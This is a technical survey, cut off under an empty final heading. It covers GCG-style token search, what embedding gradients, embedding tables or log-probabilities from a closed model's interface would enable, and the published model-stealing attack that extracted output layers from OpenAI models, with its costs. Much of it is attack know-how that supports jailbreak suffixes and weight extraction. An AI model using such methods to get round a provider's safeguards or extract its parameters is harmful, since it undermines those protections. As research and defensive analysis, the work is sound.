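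These results and those of Rando and Vaiter are compatible. A model might produce a natural sentence anyway, and 100 free tokens offer many ways to encourage it. A model is unlikely to produce ten random tokens on its own, and a 15-token prompt leaves little room for weak choices. The gradient seems to become more useful as good replacements become rarer. BEAST often beat GCG in ADAPT's benchmark, where the model's own predictions supplied many good candidates. On random targets those predictions were useless, and BEAST came close to last.

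The comparison somewhat disadvantages searches without gradients. *Claudini* removed components designed to overcome safety training, such as the prompt templates and special starting text that PRS originally used. It also reports tuned settings only for methods with gradients. Tuning lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, so PRS might have improved too, but it would have needed a far larger gain than GCG's to catch up.

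The two leading methods in the table, I-GCG and TAO-Attack, both change how GCG ranks tokens, which supports the idea that a better ranking helps. *Claudini* uses the name I-GCG for the altered gradient of Li, Guo and colleagues. The I-GCG that Xu and colleagues combined with TAO-Attack's ranking was a different method, a search that can replace several tokens per step. After tuning, I-GCG improved to 2.51 and kept its lead over GCG. TAO-Attack got slightly worse, at 3.46, so its advantage over GCG may have come from better default settings.

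However, using the gradient does not guarantee success. AutoPrompt, which changes only one position in each batch of candidates, had twice the loss of GCG, and PEZ, which tests no alternatives, did no better than LLS.

PGD and ADC, two methods that move through mixtures of tokens, did much better than PEZ. Their average losses were 4.44 and 4.47, about the same as GCG's. The AI agents built their best methods on ADC and reached a loss of 1.85, although on Llama-2-7B these methods were no better than plain GCG. A search can therefore benefit greatly from the gradient without scoring a large batch of candidates at every step, provided it can feed mixtures into the network.

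### Dividing the credit

The number of candidates GCG uses gives an estimate of how much it relies on exact scoring. Li, Guo and colleagues argue that if the gradient were perfectly accurate, GCG would need to shortlist only one token, and exact scoring would have nothing to correct. They compared GCG's default settings, which shortlist 256 tokens per position and score 512 candidates per step, with a smaller search that shortlisted 4 tokens and scored 20 candidates. The table shows how often each search produced the target text exactly.

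| Model | 512 candidates, true gradient | 20 candidates, true gradient | 20 candidates, altered gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 60% | 54% | 87% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 58% | 37% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 95% | 73% | 94% |

Cutting the candidates from 512 to 20 lowered success by 6 to 22 percentage points, but reduced the time per prompt on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 85 minutes to 3. That level of success would be hard to explain if the shortlist were no better than random tokens, because the four best-ranked tokens at a position are only one in 8,000 of Llama-2's vocabulary. With the altered gradient, 20 candidates did about as well as 512, or better. Much of GCG's exact scoring therefore compensates for the gradient's inaccurate ranking.

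Removing the selection step altogether does far more damage. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) reports such a test for a search that gets its candidates from a diffusion model instead of a gradient. When the search chose tokens at random instead of taking the best ones, its rate of exact matches fell from 100% to zero. The same would probably happen to GCG, since most tokens on its shortlists do not improve the prompt.

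To see how the two parts combine, suppose that one in 10,000 possible replacements would greatly improve the prompt, and that one in 500 of those on the gradient's shortlists would.

| Search step | Chance of making a great replacement |
|---|---|
| One token from the shortlist, no scoring | 0.2% |
| Best of 512 random tokens | 5% |
| Best of 512 tokens from the shortlist | 64% |

In this example, exact scoring multiplies the chance by about 320 and the shortlist by about 13. If one in 100 random replacements were good, a random set of 512 would almost always include one, so the shortlist would hardly matter. No single percentage can therefore divide the credit between the two. On present evidence, exact scoring is essential to GCG and can be enough on its own for easy tasks. On hard tasks, whether the search makes progress within a realistic budget depends on the shortlist.

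It is still uncertain how much the shortlist contributes, because none of these experiments replaces GCG's shortlist with random tokens and leaves everything else unchanged. Adding that version of GCG to *Claudini*'s comparison would measure this contribution.

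## Are embedding gradients enough for token search on a closed model?

Suppose the provider of a closed model added a function to its interface that takes a prompt and a target text, runs a forward and a backward pass, and returns the embedding gradient g for every position in the prompt. The weights, including the embedding matrix E, stay on the provider's machines.

That function alone would not make token search possible, because GCG also needs the rows of E to draw up its shortlists and exact losses to choose between candidates. If the user had these too, they could run GCG on the closed model much as on an open one, although some recent architectures would make the shortlists less accurate.

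### What each kind of access allows

In this table, "derived" marks an answer that follows from the mathematics, and "reported" marks one that researchers have demonstrated on open models.

| What the user gets | Soft-prompt tuning | Token shortlist | GCG | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | First step only | No | No | Derived |
| g and embedding injection | Yes | No | No | Soft prompts reported, the rest derived |
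| g and E | First step only | Yes | No | Derived |
| g, E and exact scores | First step only | Yes | Yes | GCG reported, the rest derived |
| One-hot gradients and exact scores | No | Yes | Yes | Derived |

A user who has only g can't rank tokens, because each token's score also depends on its row of E, which the user doesn't have. Collecting more gradients doesn't necessarily help. If the rows of E for "green" and "grey" were swapped, their scores would swap too, but g would stay the same for every prompt that contains neither word, because neither embedding enters the network. The user couldn't work out from any number of these gradients which of the two tables the model uses.

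The gradient still contains some information about positions. If g is much longer at position 7 than at position 12, a small change to the embedding at position 7 can affect the objective more than an equally small change at position 12. Someone with exact scores could therefore try more random tokens at position 7. But whether any token lies in a useful direction from the current one again depends on E.

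A user who also has E can rank the tokens by multiplying E by g locally, which gives the same shortlist that the provider would get. GCG still needs the exact loss of each candidate.

The gradient function could supply these losses too. The forward pass computes the objective before the backward pass starts, so returning that number along with g would take no extra compute. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, as *Claudini* assumes, scoring candidates this way would take three times as much compute as necessary. The ordinary text interface is no substitute, since Michaelov and colleagues know of no recent closed model that returns the probability of a token the user picks.

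A user with g and E but no exact scores could still use PEZ, which tests no candidates and needs gradients only at real tokens. However, PEZ was far weaker than GCG in *Claudini*'s comparison.

With embedding injection but no access to the embedding matrix E, a user can train a soft prompt but can't round it to tokens. Rounding requires the rows of E, as does a search through mixtures of tokens.

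### The right table in the wrong coordinates

Another model's embedding table can't replace the closed model's E, because its coordinates would not match those of g. The gpt-oss table, for example, has a row for every ordinary GPT-4o token but would still have this problem. Even a perfect copy of the closed model's own E fails if it is in different coordinates from g.

The four colour tokens show how serious the problem is. In this copy, every row of E is rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, while g is still (0.5, −1).

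| Token | True row | Row in the copy | True score | Score from the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| blue | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.5 |
| red | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | −1 |
| grey | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 2 | −1.5 |

Turning the table one way has the same effect as turning g the other way, so these are also the scores the true table would give for g = (−1, −0.5). The ranking is reversed, so green, which has the best true score, comes last, and a shortlist of one would contain grey.

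Inspecting the copy alone wouldn't reveal the error, because the rotated rows have the same lengths as the true ones and the same distances and angles between them. Green is still as close to blue as before, so someone could use the copy to find tokens with similar meanings and get correct answers every time.

The choice of coordinates doesn't matter as long as g and E share them. If the copy is E G, where G is any invertible matrix of d rows and d columns, the matching gradient is G⁻¹ g, and

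(E G)(G⁻¹ g) = E g

The scores go wrong only when a table in one set of coordinates meets a gradient in another.

In a real model, an arbitrary rotation would usually make the ranking meaningless, though it would rarely reverse it. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a vector and a randomly rotated copy typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so the shortlist would be little better than a random draw.

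To correct the copy, the user must find G, which at this width is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with about 16.8 million unknowns. Even if the user knew that G was a pure rotation, about 8.4 million unknowns would remain.

The true rows of 4,096 tokens would be enough to determine G if they were linearly independent, because each row gives 4,096 equations. Without any true rows, the user could try to infer G from exact scores. Each measured replacement gives one approximate equation, since the change in loss should be close to the first-order estimate. The user would need at least 16.8 million exact scores, about 65 times GCG's default budget, and errors in the first-order estimate would raise that number.

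### How E could become known

The simplest leak is an interface that returns internal activations. Layer zero, the point before the first transformer layer, holds the input embeddings. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, follows this convention in its code for Google's Gemma 3, where a request for the activations at every layer returns a list that begins with the embedding layer's output. A provider that did the same would expose rows of E.

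Collecting all of them would take very few calls. According to Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4, the vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, and the largest model accepts about 256,000 tokens at once. Two or three long prompts could therefore contain nearly every token a user can enter.

The rows would also be in the same coordinates as g, provided that g is the gradient at the point where the rows are measured. Hugging Face's Gemma 4 code multiplies each row by the square root of the embedding width before it enters the network, but this doesn't affect the ranking because the factor is the same for every token. Some older models, such as GPT-2, also add a vector for the position. This shifts all the scores at that position by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking either, as long as the user compares rows measured at the same position.

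A provider could also reveal E without returning any activations, by returning g together with the one-hot gradient. In the colour example, g = (0.5, −1) comes with a score of −1.5 for green. Suppose another prompt gives g = (1, 1) and a score of 0 for green. If green's row is (a, b), then

0.5a − b = −1.5

a + b = 0

The only solution is a = −1 and b = 1, which is green's true row. The same two gradients also determine every other row, because each gradient comes with a score for every token.

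In general, d linearly independent gradients are enough. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix Γ, and put the matching one-hot gradients side by side in S. Then S = E Γ, so

E = S Γ⁻¹

Each position in a prompt supplies one pair. At a width of 4,096, a user would need about 205 calls with a 20-token prompt, but might need only one with a 4,096-token prompt. Real gradients have rounding errors, and some are nearly parallel, so a user would collect extra pairs and fit E by least squares.

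If all the gradients lay in a smaller subspace, the user could not recover E completely. This would not affect token search, because the missing part of E would change the scores only for gradients outside that subspace.

A user who receives one-hot gradients and exact scores can already run GCG, so recovering E adds little to that search. It would let the user run methods that need the rows of E, such as PEZ, and the provider would not have to send the V scores again.

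With injection, the user can estimate the rows by a slower method. They let the model continue several texts that contain token v, then replace v with a trainable vector and use g to adjust it until the model gives those continuations the same probabilities as it did with v. The vector might be some distance from v's true row, since different vectors can have the same effect in the texts used. At 500 gradient calls per token, covering 5,000 common tokens would take 2.5 million calls.

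Exact scores also contain some information about E. Measuring the loss with token v in 4,096 different prompts gives roughly enough equations for one row, so 5,000 rows would take about 20 million scores. Both procedures are derivations that have not been tested here on a real model. A rough estimate of E could still be useful, because GCG worked well with the rough gradients that Ciosek and colleagues predicted.

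### When E is also the output layer

Many models use the same embedding table for input and output. At the output, the network compares its last vector with a row for each token, and *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025) notes that these are often the rows of the input table. Google's report *Gemma* (2024) says its models share the table to save memory. In the larger of the two models it describes, the table has about 787 million numbers. Hugging Face's Gemma 4 code also uses one table for both layers.

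In such a model, anything that reveals the output layer reveals E. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary interfaces had been revealing the output layer of closed models, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

The method depends on the model's logits, which are its output scores before it turns them into probabilities. The logits equal W h, where W is the output layer and h is the last internal vector. There may be 100,000 logits, but they depend on only as many numbers as h contains.

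Suppose the colour tokens' rows also form the output layer. If h is (1, 0), the logits for red, blue, green and grey are 1, 0, −1 and 2. If h is (0, 1), they are 0, 1, 1 and −1. For any other h, the logits are a weighted sum of these two lists. An outsider who saw the logits for many prompts would find that two lists were enough to produce all the others, and could conclude that the model's width was 2.

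Carlini and colleagues did this with thousands of prompts. They arranged the logits in a matrix and used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions. The width is the number of directions with more than negligible strength. The decomposition also gives the product W G, where G is unknown.

OpenAI's interface returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely next tokens, but it also let users add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Together, these features were enough to recover the logits. Suppose a bias of 20 lifts an unlikely token into the top five with a log-probability of −1, while the token that is normally most likely has −3. The unlikely token's biased logit is 2 higher than the other token's, so its real logit is 18 lower. One query could measure four tokens this way, and repeating it across the vocabulary gave all the logits for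 one prompt, up to a constant.

With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

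OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers extracted the full output layer only from ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. After a correction for G, the root-mean-square difference between their tables and the real ones was less than 0.0007 per entry. Calculating that correction requires the real table, which an ordinary outsider would not have.

They also proved that no amount of querying can remove the ambiguity completely. If all the vectors inside a transformer are rotated and the weights are adjusted to compensate, the new model gives the same output for every prompt. Text and probabilities therefore can't show which version the provider is running.

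For models with a common type of normalisation, one can in principle narrow G down to a rotation. The normalised vectors h all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere. The extracted coordinates stretch this sphere, and the stretched shape can be used to work out how to undo the stretching. At a width of 4,096, this means solving for about 8.4 million unknowns, and Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to do this at that size.

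The extracted table is therefore a real example of the turned copy of E. The gradient function would return g in the provider's coordinates, but the table would be in coordinates set by the decomposition. Using them together would give a meaningless shortlist, even if the model used the same table for input and output and the extraction was perfect.

An interface that returned the last internal vector h along with the logits would remove the ambiguity. Each pair of h and logits would give the equation W h = logits with h known, so d independent pairs would determine W by the same linear algebra as the paired gradients. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the low precision of stored weights might also resolve the ambiguity. Providers often store weights with only 4 or 8 bits each, and in principle only one G puts every entry of the table on an allowed value. Finding that G is very hard in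 general, though perhaps not in every case.

After learning of the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. It had earlier removed an option that gave log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens, and that option would have made the attack even cheaper.

A user who can set token biases can recover logits even without log-probabilities. The user raises a token's bias until that token becomes the model's first choice, and the amount required shows how far its logit was below the highest one. The best version of this approach took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the original attack.

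### Obstacles in practice

Even a user with g, the right E and exact scores would control only part of the model's input. As Zou and colleagues point out, the provider places the text that someone types into a chatbot inside a system prompt and other fixed text that the user can't change.

Hidden text doesn't prevent the search if the provider computes g and the losses on the full input, because both then reflect that text. The search goes wrong if the gradient function runs the user's prompt alone while the chatbot adds instructions, or if those instructions change between the search and the use of the prompt. For example, a prompt that depends on the current date in the system text may stop working the next day.

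An unknown tokenizer is a more basic problem. The function returns one gradient per token, so a user who doesn't know the token boundaries can't match the gradients to the text. To use the rows of E, the user would also need a list of the tokens they represent. Checking that a candidate splits into the intended tokens when typed requires the tokenizer too. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and another provider could solve the problem by returning the token boundaries with each gradient.

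GCG also relies on the same prompt always having the same loss. On a shared server, the result can depend slightly on how the software groups and arranges requests. In one person's *Bug Report* on Hugging Face's site, padding (filler that the model should ignore) shifted individual logits by up to 0.5 to 0.66 in text-only prompts, which the reporter counted as unaffected. A shift of 0.5 changes a token's odds by a factor of about 1.65. These are the largest shifts among all the tokens, so the effect on the loss would normally be smaller.

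Small variations in the measured loss matter because GCG keeps the best of many measurements. Suppose repeated calls with one prompt give losses with a standard deviation of 0.02. If 512 candidates all had the same true loss, the lowest measurement would still be about 0.06 below the average. That would hide a real improvement of 0.01. The user could measure the ten best candidates again before choosing, and averaging four measurements of each would halve the standard deviation. These variations affect the shortlist less, since GCG needs only a rough gradient to make it.

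Call limits slow exact scoring far more than gradients. GCG's default search needs 500 gradient calls and 256,000 exact scores. Scoring would take eight and a half hours at 500 scores a minute, or about 18 days at 10 a minute. An interface that scored 512 prompts in one call would reduce the search to about 1,000 calls.

Another solution is to score fewer candidates at each step. With the 20 per step that Li, Guo and colleagues tried, the default 500 steps need 10,000 scores, which takes 17 hours at 10 a minute. The success rate is somewhat lower with this smaller search.

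Large numbers of calls were possible in early 2024. The attack on babbage used up to 40 million queries, more than 150 times as many as GCG needs. But the prompts were very short and the model was small and cheap, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a search on a leading model would cost today.

### Models that look up the token again

The formula E times g assumes that a token affects the network only through its input embedding. This assumption fails for Google's Gemma 3n and the two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, because each transformer layer also receives its own vector for the token. *Google's Gemma 3n model overview* explains that these vectors can stay in storage outside main memory until the layers need them, which helps the model run on phones and laptops.

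E2B has 35 layers. According to a talk by the Google DeepMind researcher Cassidy Hardin (AI Engineer, *Inside Gemma 4*, 2026), the main embedding is 1,536 numbers wide and each layer's extra vector has 256. A token therefore has 35 × 256 = 8,960 numbers in the later tables, nearly six times as many as in its row of E. These tables account for most of the difference between the model's 5.1 billion total parameters and its 2.3 billion "effective" ones.

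Raschka's *Per-Layer Embeddings* describes how Gemma 4 prepares these vectors. The model looks up the token's ID in a separate table and adds the result to a linear transformation of the normal input embedding. Each layer then uses its own slice of the sum.

The gradient g at the input includes the transformed part, because changing the input embedding changes it too. It misses the part from the separate table. The full first-order estimate for replacing token u with token v is

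L(v) − L(u) ≈ (E_v − E_u) · g + Σ_l (P_lv − P_lu) · r_l

where P_lv is token v's row in the table for layer l, and r_l is the gradient with respect to the vector looked up there. An interface that returns only g gives the user the first term, even if the user has all of E.

The missing terms could change the ranking. In the colour example, g predicts a change of −2 for green and −1.5 for blue. If the later lookups contributed +2.5 for green and −0.2 for blue, the full estimates would be +0.5 and −1.7, and only blue would look like an improvement.

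Exact scoring would still work because it runs the whole model on the real tokens, so GCG could continue with a poorer shortlist. The Gemma models are open, so researchers could find out how much poorer the shortlist is by running GCG once with E times g and once with the full estimate, keeping everything else the same.

The later lookups also interfere with recovering E from paired gradients. The one-hot gradient is the derivative with respect to the token's identity, so a complete gradient includes every lookup and no longer equals E times g. Solving S = E Γ would then give inconsistent answers. The user could detect this by counting the independent directions in the one-hot gradients, much as Carlini and colleagues did with logits. An ordinary model of width 1,536 would have at most 1,536 independent directions, whereas E2B could have up to 1,536 + 8,960 = 10,496.

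Embedding injection needs changes as well, because a vector that matches no token has no token number to look up in the later tables. When Hugging Face's Gemma 4 code receives only such vectors, it searches E for exact matches and stops with an error if it finds none. The caller can also supply the per-layer vectors separately, which is how the model handles images, whose vectors don't match tokens either.

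vLLM, a program for serving language models, has a similar arrangement for Gemma 3n. It computes the per-layer vectors from the token numbers in advance and stores them, because the forward pass receives only the input embeddings. A soft prompt could use the per-layer vectors of some fixed placeholder token, or training could adjust them along with the input vectors.

*L³* (2026) uses the same idea in a middle layer, which takes the token's ID along with its usual internal vector and uses the ID to select extra parameters. Since the ID is known as soon as the model produces the token, the software can fetch those parameters while earlier layers are still running. Raschka notes that per-layer embeddings could also be added to larger models, though they might help less there. Someone using a closed model might not know whether it has such lookups, and would need to test for them before relying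 on g and E for the whole estimate.

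## What can be done on a closed model without gradients?

A user who can't get the gradient g can still try a prompt, score the result and try another. If the service only exchanges text, the prompts can be in ordinary language. *ExecTune* (2026) lists several such methods. PromptBreeder varies prompts by trial and error and keeps the better ones, while in GEPA a language model reads the results and suggests changes. These methods work on any chatbot, but they are unlikely to reach the odd token combinations that token search finds, because a language model writes the candidates.

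Other methods try to replace the gradient itself, and some of them need more from the service than text.

| Approach | What the service must accept | What it must return |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompts without derivatives | Vectors | Text or probabilities to score |
| Token search by exact scoring | Text | The probability of a chosen text |
| Guidance from an open surrogate | Text | Text, or probabilities for checking the surrogate |
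| Elicitation from samples | An empty prompt | Many long samples |

### Tuning soft prompts by trial and error

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, tuned soft prompts using only the model's outputs. The model was RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights, and each prompt had 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or 51,200 numbers in all. Nudging each number separately to find its slope would take 51,200 forward passes for a single gradient. They therefore searched over only 500 numbers, z, and used a fixed random matrix A to turn these into a full prompt:

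p = p₀ + A z

Here p₀ consists of the embeddings of 50 randomly chosen tokens. The search covers only a thin random slice of all possible prompts, which could easily miss the good ones. Sun and colleagues expected it to work because tuning a few hundred numbers, spread over all of RoBERTa's weights by a random projection, had earlier given 90% of the performance of full tuning.

The optimiser, called CMA-ES, is an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a normal distribution over z. Each round has four steps.

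1. Draw 20 candidates for z from the distribution.
2. Turn each one into a prompt and send it to the model with the training examples.
3. Calculate each candidate's loss from the logits that come back.
4. Move and reshape the distribution so that it favours candidates like the best ones.

The usual budget of 8,000 calls allows 400 rounds. The table gives the average score on seven tasks, which cover sentiment, topics, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Each task had 16 training examples per class. In the last column, the three tasks that compare two sentences started from a prompt that Sun and colleagues had already trained on a large public dataset of the same kind.

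| Method | Average score | With a pre-trained prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten template only | 62.6 | – |
| Soft prompt, gradients | 63.5 | 74.4 |
| Soft prompt, Black-Box Tuning | 73.0 | 83.9 |
| All weights tuned | 78.9 | – |

Surprisingly, the search without gradients beat gradient descent. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient descent overfitted the few training examples, and the scores support this. On one sentiment task, the gradient-trained prompt reached 68.2% accuracy, below the 79.8% reached with the template alone. The methods also differed in how many numbers they could adjust, 51,200 for gradient descent and 500 for the evolutionary search, although Sun and colleagues write that only the optimiser differed. Running gradient descent on the same 500 numbers would have separated the effect of the optimiser from the effect of having more numbers to adjust.

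Black-Box Tuning needs a service that accepts vectors as input, and OpenAI's does not appear to. The reference page for its chat interface, *Create chat completion*, lists text, images, audio and files as the possible contents of a user's message, but not embeddings. It also works best when the service returns probabilities. When Sun and colleagues used accuracy as the score instead of a loss based on logits, results were significantly worse, because most small changes to a prompt don't change any answer.

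### Later versions and their extra requirements

*BBTv2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2022) adjusts vectors at all 24 layers of RoBERTa-large, one layer at a time, searching over 500 numbers for each. Within 8,000 calls and without a pre-trained prompt, it averaged 79.0 on the same seven tasks, compared with 71.9 for the original method and 78.9 for tuning all the weights. Like prefix tuning, it needs a service that accepts vectors inside the network as well as at the input.

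The original method also had a weakness that did not show up with RoBERTa. With BERT-large and BART-large, it classified every training example correctly but barely improved on new ones. In the newer version, Sun and colleagues fixed this by scaling the random matrix so that the prompt vectors had about the same spread as the model's word embeddings. A user would therefore need to know that spread, which is a single number and contains almost no other information about E.

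*CBP-Tuning* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested the original method on a larger and more recent model, LLaMA-2-7B, using four sets of common-sense questions. Accuracy rose by 9 points on one set, but the average across all four fell by 6 points. In the paper's alternative, the provider first uses gradients to train a small network that generates soft prompts for a whole field, such as medicine. The user then adjusts 500 of this network's input numbers with CMA-ES, which took only 300 calls in the common-sense tests.

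Most of the improvement came from the provider's part. On medical questions, Qwen-2.5-3B rose from 39.1% to 67.3% with the provider's network alone and to 68.2% after the user's search. LLaMA-2-7B rose from 1.5% to 24.5% and then 28.9%, but guessing on these four-option questions would give 25%, so the model had mainly learned to answer in the right format. The generator takes the average embedding of the user's text as input, so it has to run on the provider's machine unless the user has the relevant rows of E.

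### Estimating the embedding gradient

With embedding injection, a user can also estimate g from forward passes. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, did this to make a model's continuations less toxic. They added random noise U to all the prompt's embeddings X, measured how much the toxicity score Φ changed, and averaged over N such probes:

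g ≈ (1/N) Σ_i [Φ(X + μU_i) − Φ(X)] / μ × U_i

where μ is the size of the noise. A direction that raises the score gets a positive weight, and one that lowers it a negative weight. The score came from an external program that read the model's text, so the method required no probabilities.

They used GPT-2 Large and 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The share of prompts for which at least one of three continuations was toxic fell from 63.9% to 0.3% after about three steps per prompt. As in Hou and colleagues' experiment, the adjusted vectors always rounded back to the original words, so the improvement can't be turned into text.

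The gradient estimate must have been poor. If the objective is roughly linear over the probes, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient is typically about √(N / (N + D)), where N is the number of probes and D is the number of values being probed. Saglam and Kalogerias used 16 probes on Llama 3.1-8B, where a ten-token prompt has D = 40,960. This gives a cosine of 0.02, so each step is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that the task doesn't need an exact direction. The stopping rule probably helped too, since the procedure ran until the text scored below 0.5, the same threshold that defined a toxic continuation. Random steps with the same stopping rule would be a useful control.

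Token search would need a better estimate. Ciosek and colleagues' search succeeded with predicted gradients whose similarity to the true ones was about 0.39. At a width of 4,096, matching this would take about 735 probes per position at every step, or 14,700 for a 20-token prompt. GCG by default scores only 512 candidates per step, so a user who could make 14,700 calls per step would do better to test tokens directly.

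A larger prompt needs more probes. *ZIP* (2025) reports that on 11 image-classification datasets, tuning with estimated gradients performed worse as the number of prompt values increased. Black-Box Tuning avoids this problem by searching over 500 numbers.

### Searching with exact scores alone

Even if a service accepted only text, token search would be possible in principle as long as the service returned the log-probability of any target the user chose. The user could compare prompts by these log-probabilities, and the candidates could be random, as in Rando and Vaiter's search.

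The number of extra calls a search needs without a shortlist depends on how rare good replacements are. If, as in the earlier example, one in 10,000 random replacements would greatly improve the prompt, compared with one in 500 on the shortlist, a random search would need 20 times as many calls for the same chance of success. GCG's 256,000 exact scores would become about 5.1 million, and at 500 scores a minute the search would take a week instead of eight and a half hours. On easier tasks, where good replacements are common, the difference would be much smaller.

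A service doesn't have to return the full distribution to be useful. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, explain why a short list of likely tokens is enough for questions with two possible answers. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant C that depends on the whole vocabulary, so C cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

log P(Yes) − log P(No) = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

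If the service returns log-probabilities of −0.4 for "Yes" and −1.6 for "No", the difference is 1.2. A prompt that raises the difference to 2.0 makes "Yes" more likely relative to "No", whatever happens to the other tokens.

This works only while both answers are on the list. If the target is missing, the user knows only that it is less likely than the last token listed, and can't see whether a new prompt has raised its probability from one in a billion to one in a million. A target of several tokens is harder to score, because the score depends on the probability of each token given the previous ones, and most services report probabilities only for text the model has generated.

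### Which probabilities remain available

Providers now return less information than they used to. Chlenski and colleagues left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their experiments because neither gives users log-probabilities. Anthropic lets customers call Claude through software written for OpenAI's interface, but the Chinese version of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability setting as ignored.

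OpenAI seems to provide log-probabilities only when the model doesn't reason before answering. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces this restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. But the user who started *GPT-5.1/5.2* received log-probabilities from both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after switching reasoning off.

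Reasoning would make exact scoring harder even if the API returned probabilities. The model writes a different chain of reasoning each time, and the probability of the answer depends on that reasoning. One call would therefore give only a noisy estimate of a prompt's score, and the user would have to average the scores from several calls for each candidate prompt.

Researchers have also used the loss that a fine-tuning service reports as a signal for prompt search.

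### Using an open model as a surrogate

A user who can't get gradients from a closed model can compute them on an open one. The user can search for prompts on the open model and then try the results on the closed one, or use the open model only to propose candidates, as *PAL* does. An open model can also make soft prompts useful without injecting embeddings into the closed model. Zhao and colleagues describe InstructZero, which tunes a soft prompt for an open model so that it writes good instructions for the closed one. The soft prompt stays on the user's machine, and only text is sent to the provider.

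Other methods use a surrogate to correct the output instead of the prompt. Proxy-tuning trains a small open model for a task, measures how training changed its predictions, and applies the same change to the large model's predictions. If training raised the small model's logit for "Yes" by 1.5, the user would add 1.5 to the large model's. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) compares methods of this kind on pairs such as Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B. The larger model in each pair was open too, and the experiments used its logits for chosen tokens, which many closed services would not provide.

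All of these methods assume that the surrogate resembles the closed model in some way. Chlenski and colleagues measured the resemblance for eleven models: four Llama models, four Qwen models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage containing the evidence. They made two comparisons for every pair of models:

- Prediction: do the models favour "Yes" over "No" to a similar degree on the same questions?
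- Attribution: when one sentence disappears from the prompt, does that preference change by a similar amount in both?

They measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other model's values explains. These figures are medians over pairs of models.

| Comparison | Prediction r² | Attribution r² |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.72 | 0.45 |
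| Open model with closed model | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| All pairs, correct answer "yes" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| All pairs, correct answer "no" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| All pairs, removing single words | 0.72 | 0.17 |

Models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences. Part of the higher agreement on predictions came from the models getting the same questions right. Among questions with the same correct answer, models agreed about as much on attributions as on predictions. The attribution agreement score of 0.45 was well above the 0.175 that remained after shuffling the attributions, and well below the 0.91 or more for a model compared with itself.

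The single-word result matters most for token search, because replacing a token is more like removing a word than removing a sentence. An r² of 0.17 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41. That may be enough for a rough shortlist if the user can check the candidates on the closed model, but it is a weak basis for choosing a word without those checks. Chlenski and colleagues tested ordinary passages, so agreement could be lower on the garbled prompts that searches often produce.

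Accuracy also varied widely between questions. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. In the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, it identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time. Guessing would give 29%, and picking sentences by word overlap gave 63%. On the other questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Its confidence in its own answer did not predict when it would identify the right sentence.

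### Why a surrogate can't find another model's features

A user can't apply a feature's direction w to another model's activations, because they have different coordinates and often a different width. The user can look for a feature in the surrogate that responds to the same pattern and build a text that activates it strongly. But the closed model returns only an answer to that text, so the user can't tell whether its feature responded or whether it has such a feature.

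An open model's attributions may not match a closed model's even if the two have similar internals. Among the open models, Chlenski and colleagues found that attention patterns, which describe how much each position draws on the others, were very similar (median r² = 0.90). Yet one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Removing a sentence also moved the models' final internal vectors by similar amounts (r² = 0.84), but how those movements lined up with the "Yes" minus "No" direction was much less similar across models (r² = 0.20).

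They did not test features from sparse autoencoders, but expect agreement may be low there too. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds often find different features, so even the list of features to match between two models depends partly on chance.

Log-probabilities are a limited exception, because they let a user measure some directions inside the model. The difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No" is the inner product of the model's last normalised vector with a fixed direction, the "Yes" row of the output layer minus the "No" row. If a service returns both log-probabilities, a user can calculate the exact strength of that direction and search for text that raises it, without knowing either row. The same holds for any pair of tokens whose log-probabilities the service returns, but not for directions in earlier layers or for the many final-layer directions that don't correspond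 to a pair of tokens.

### Elicitation without backpropagation

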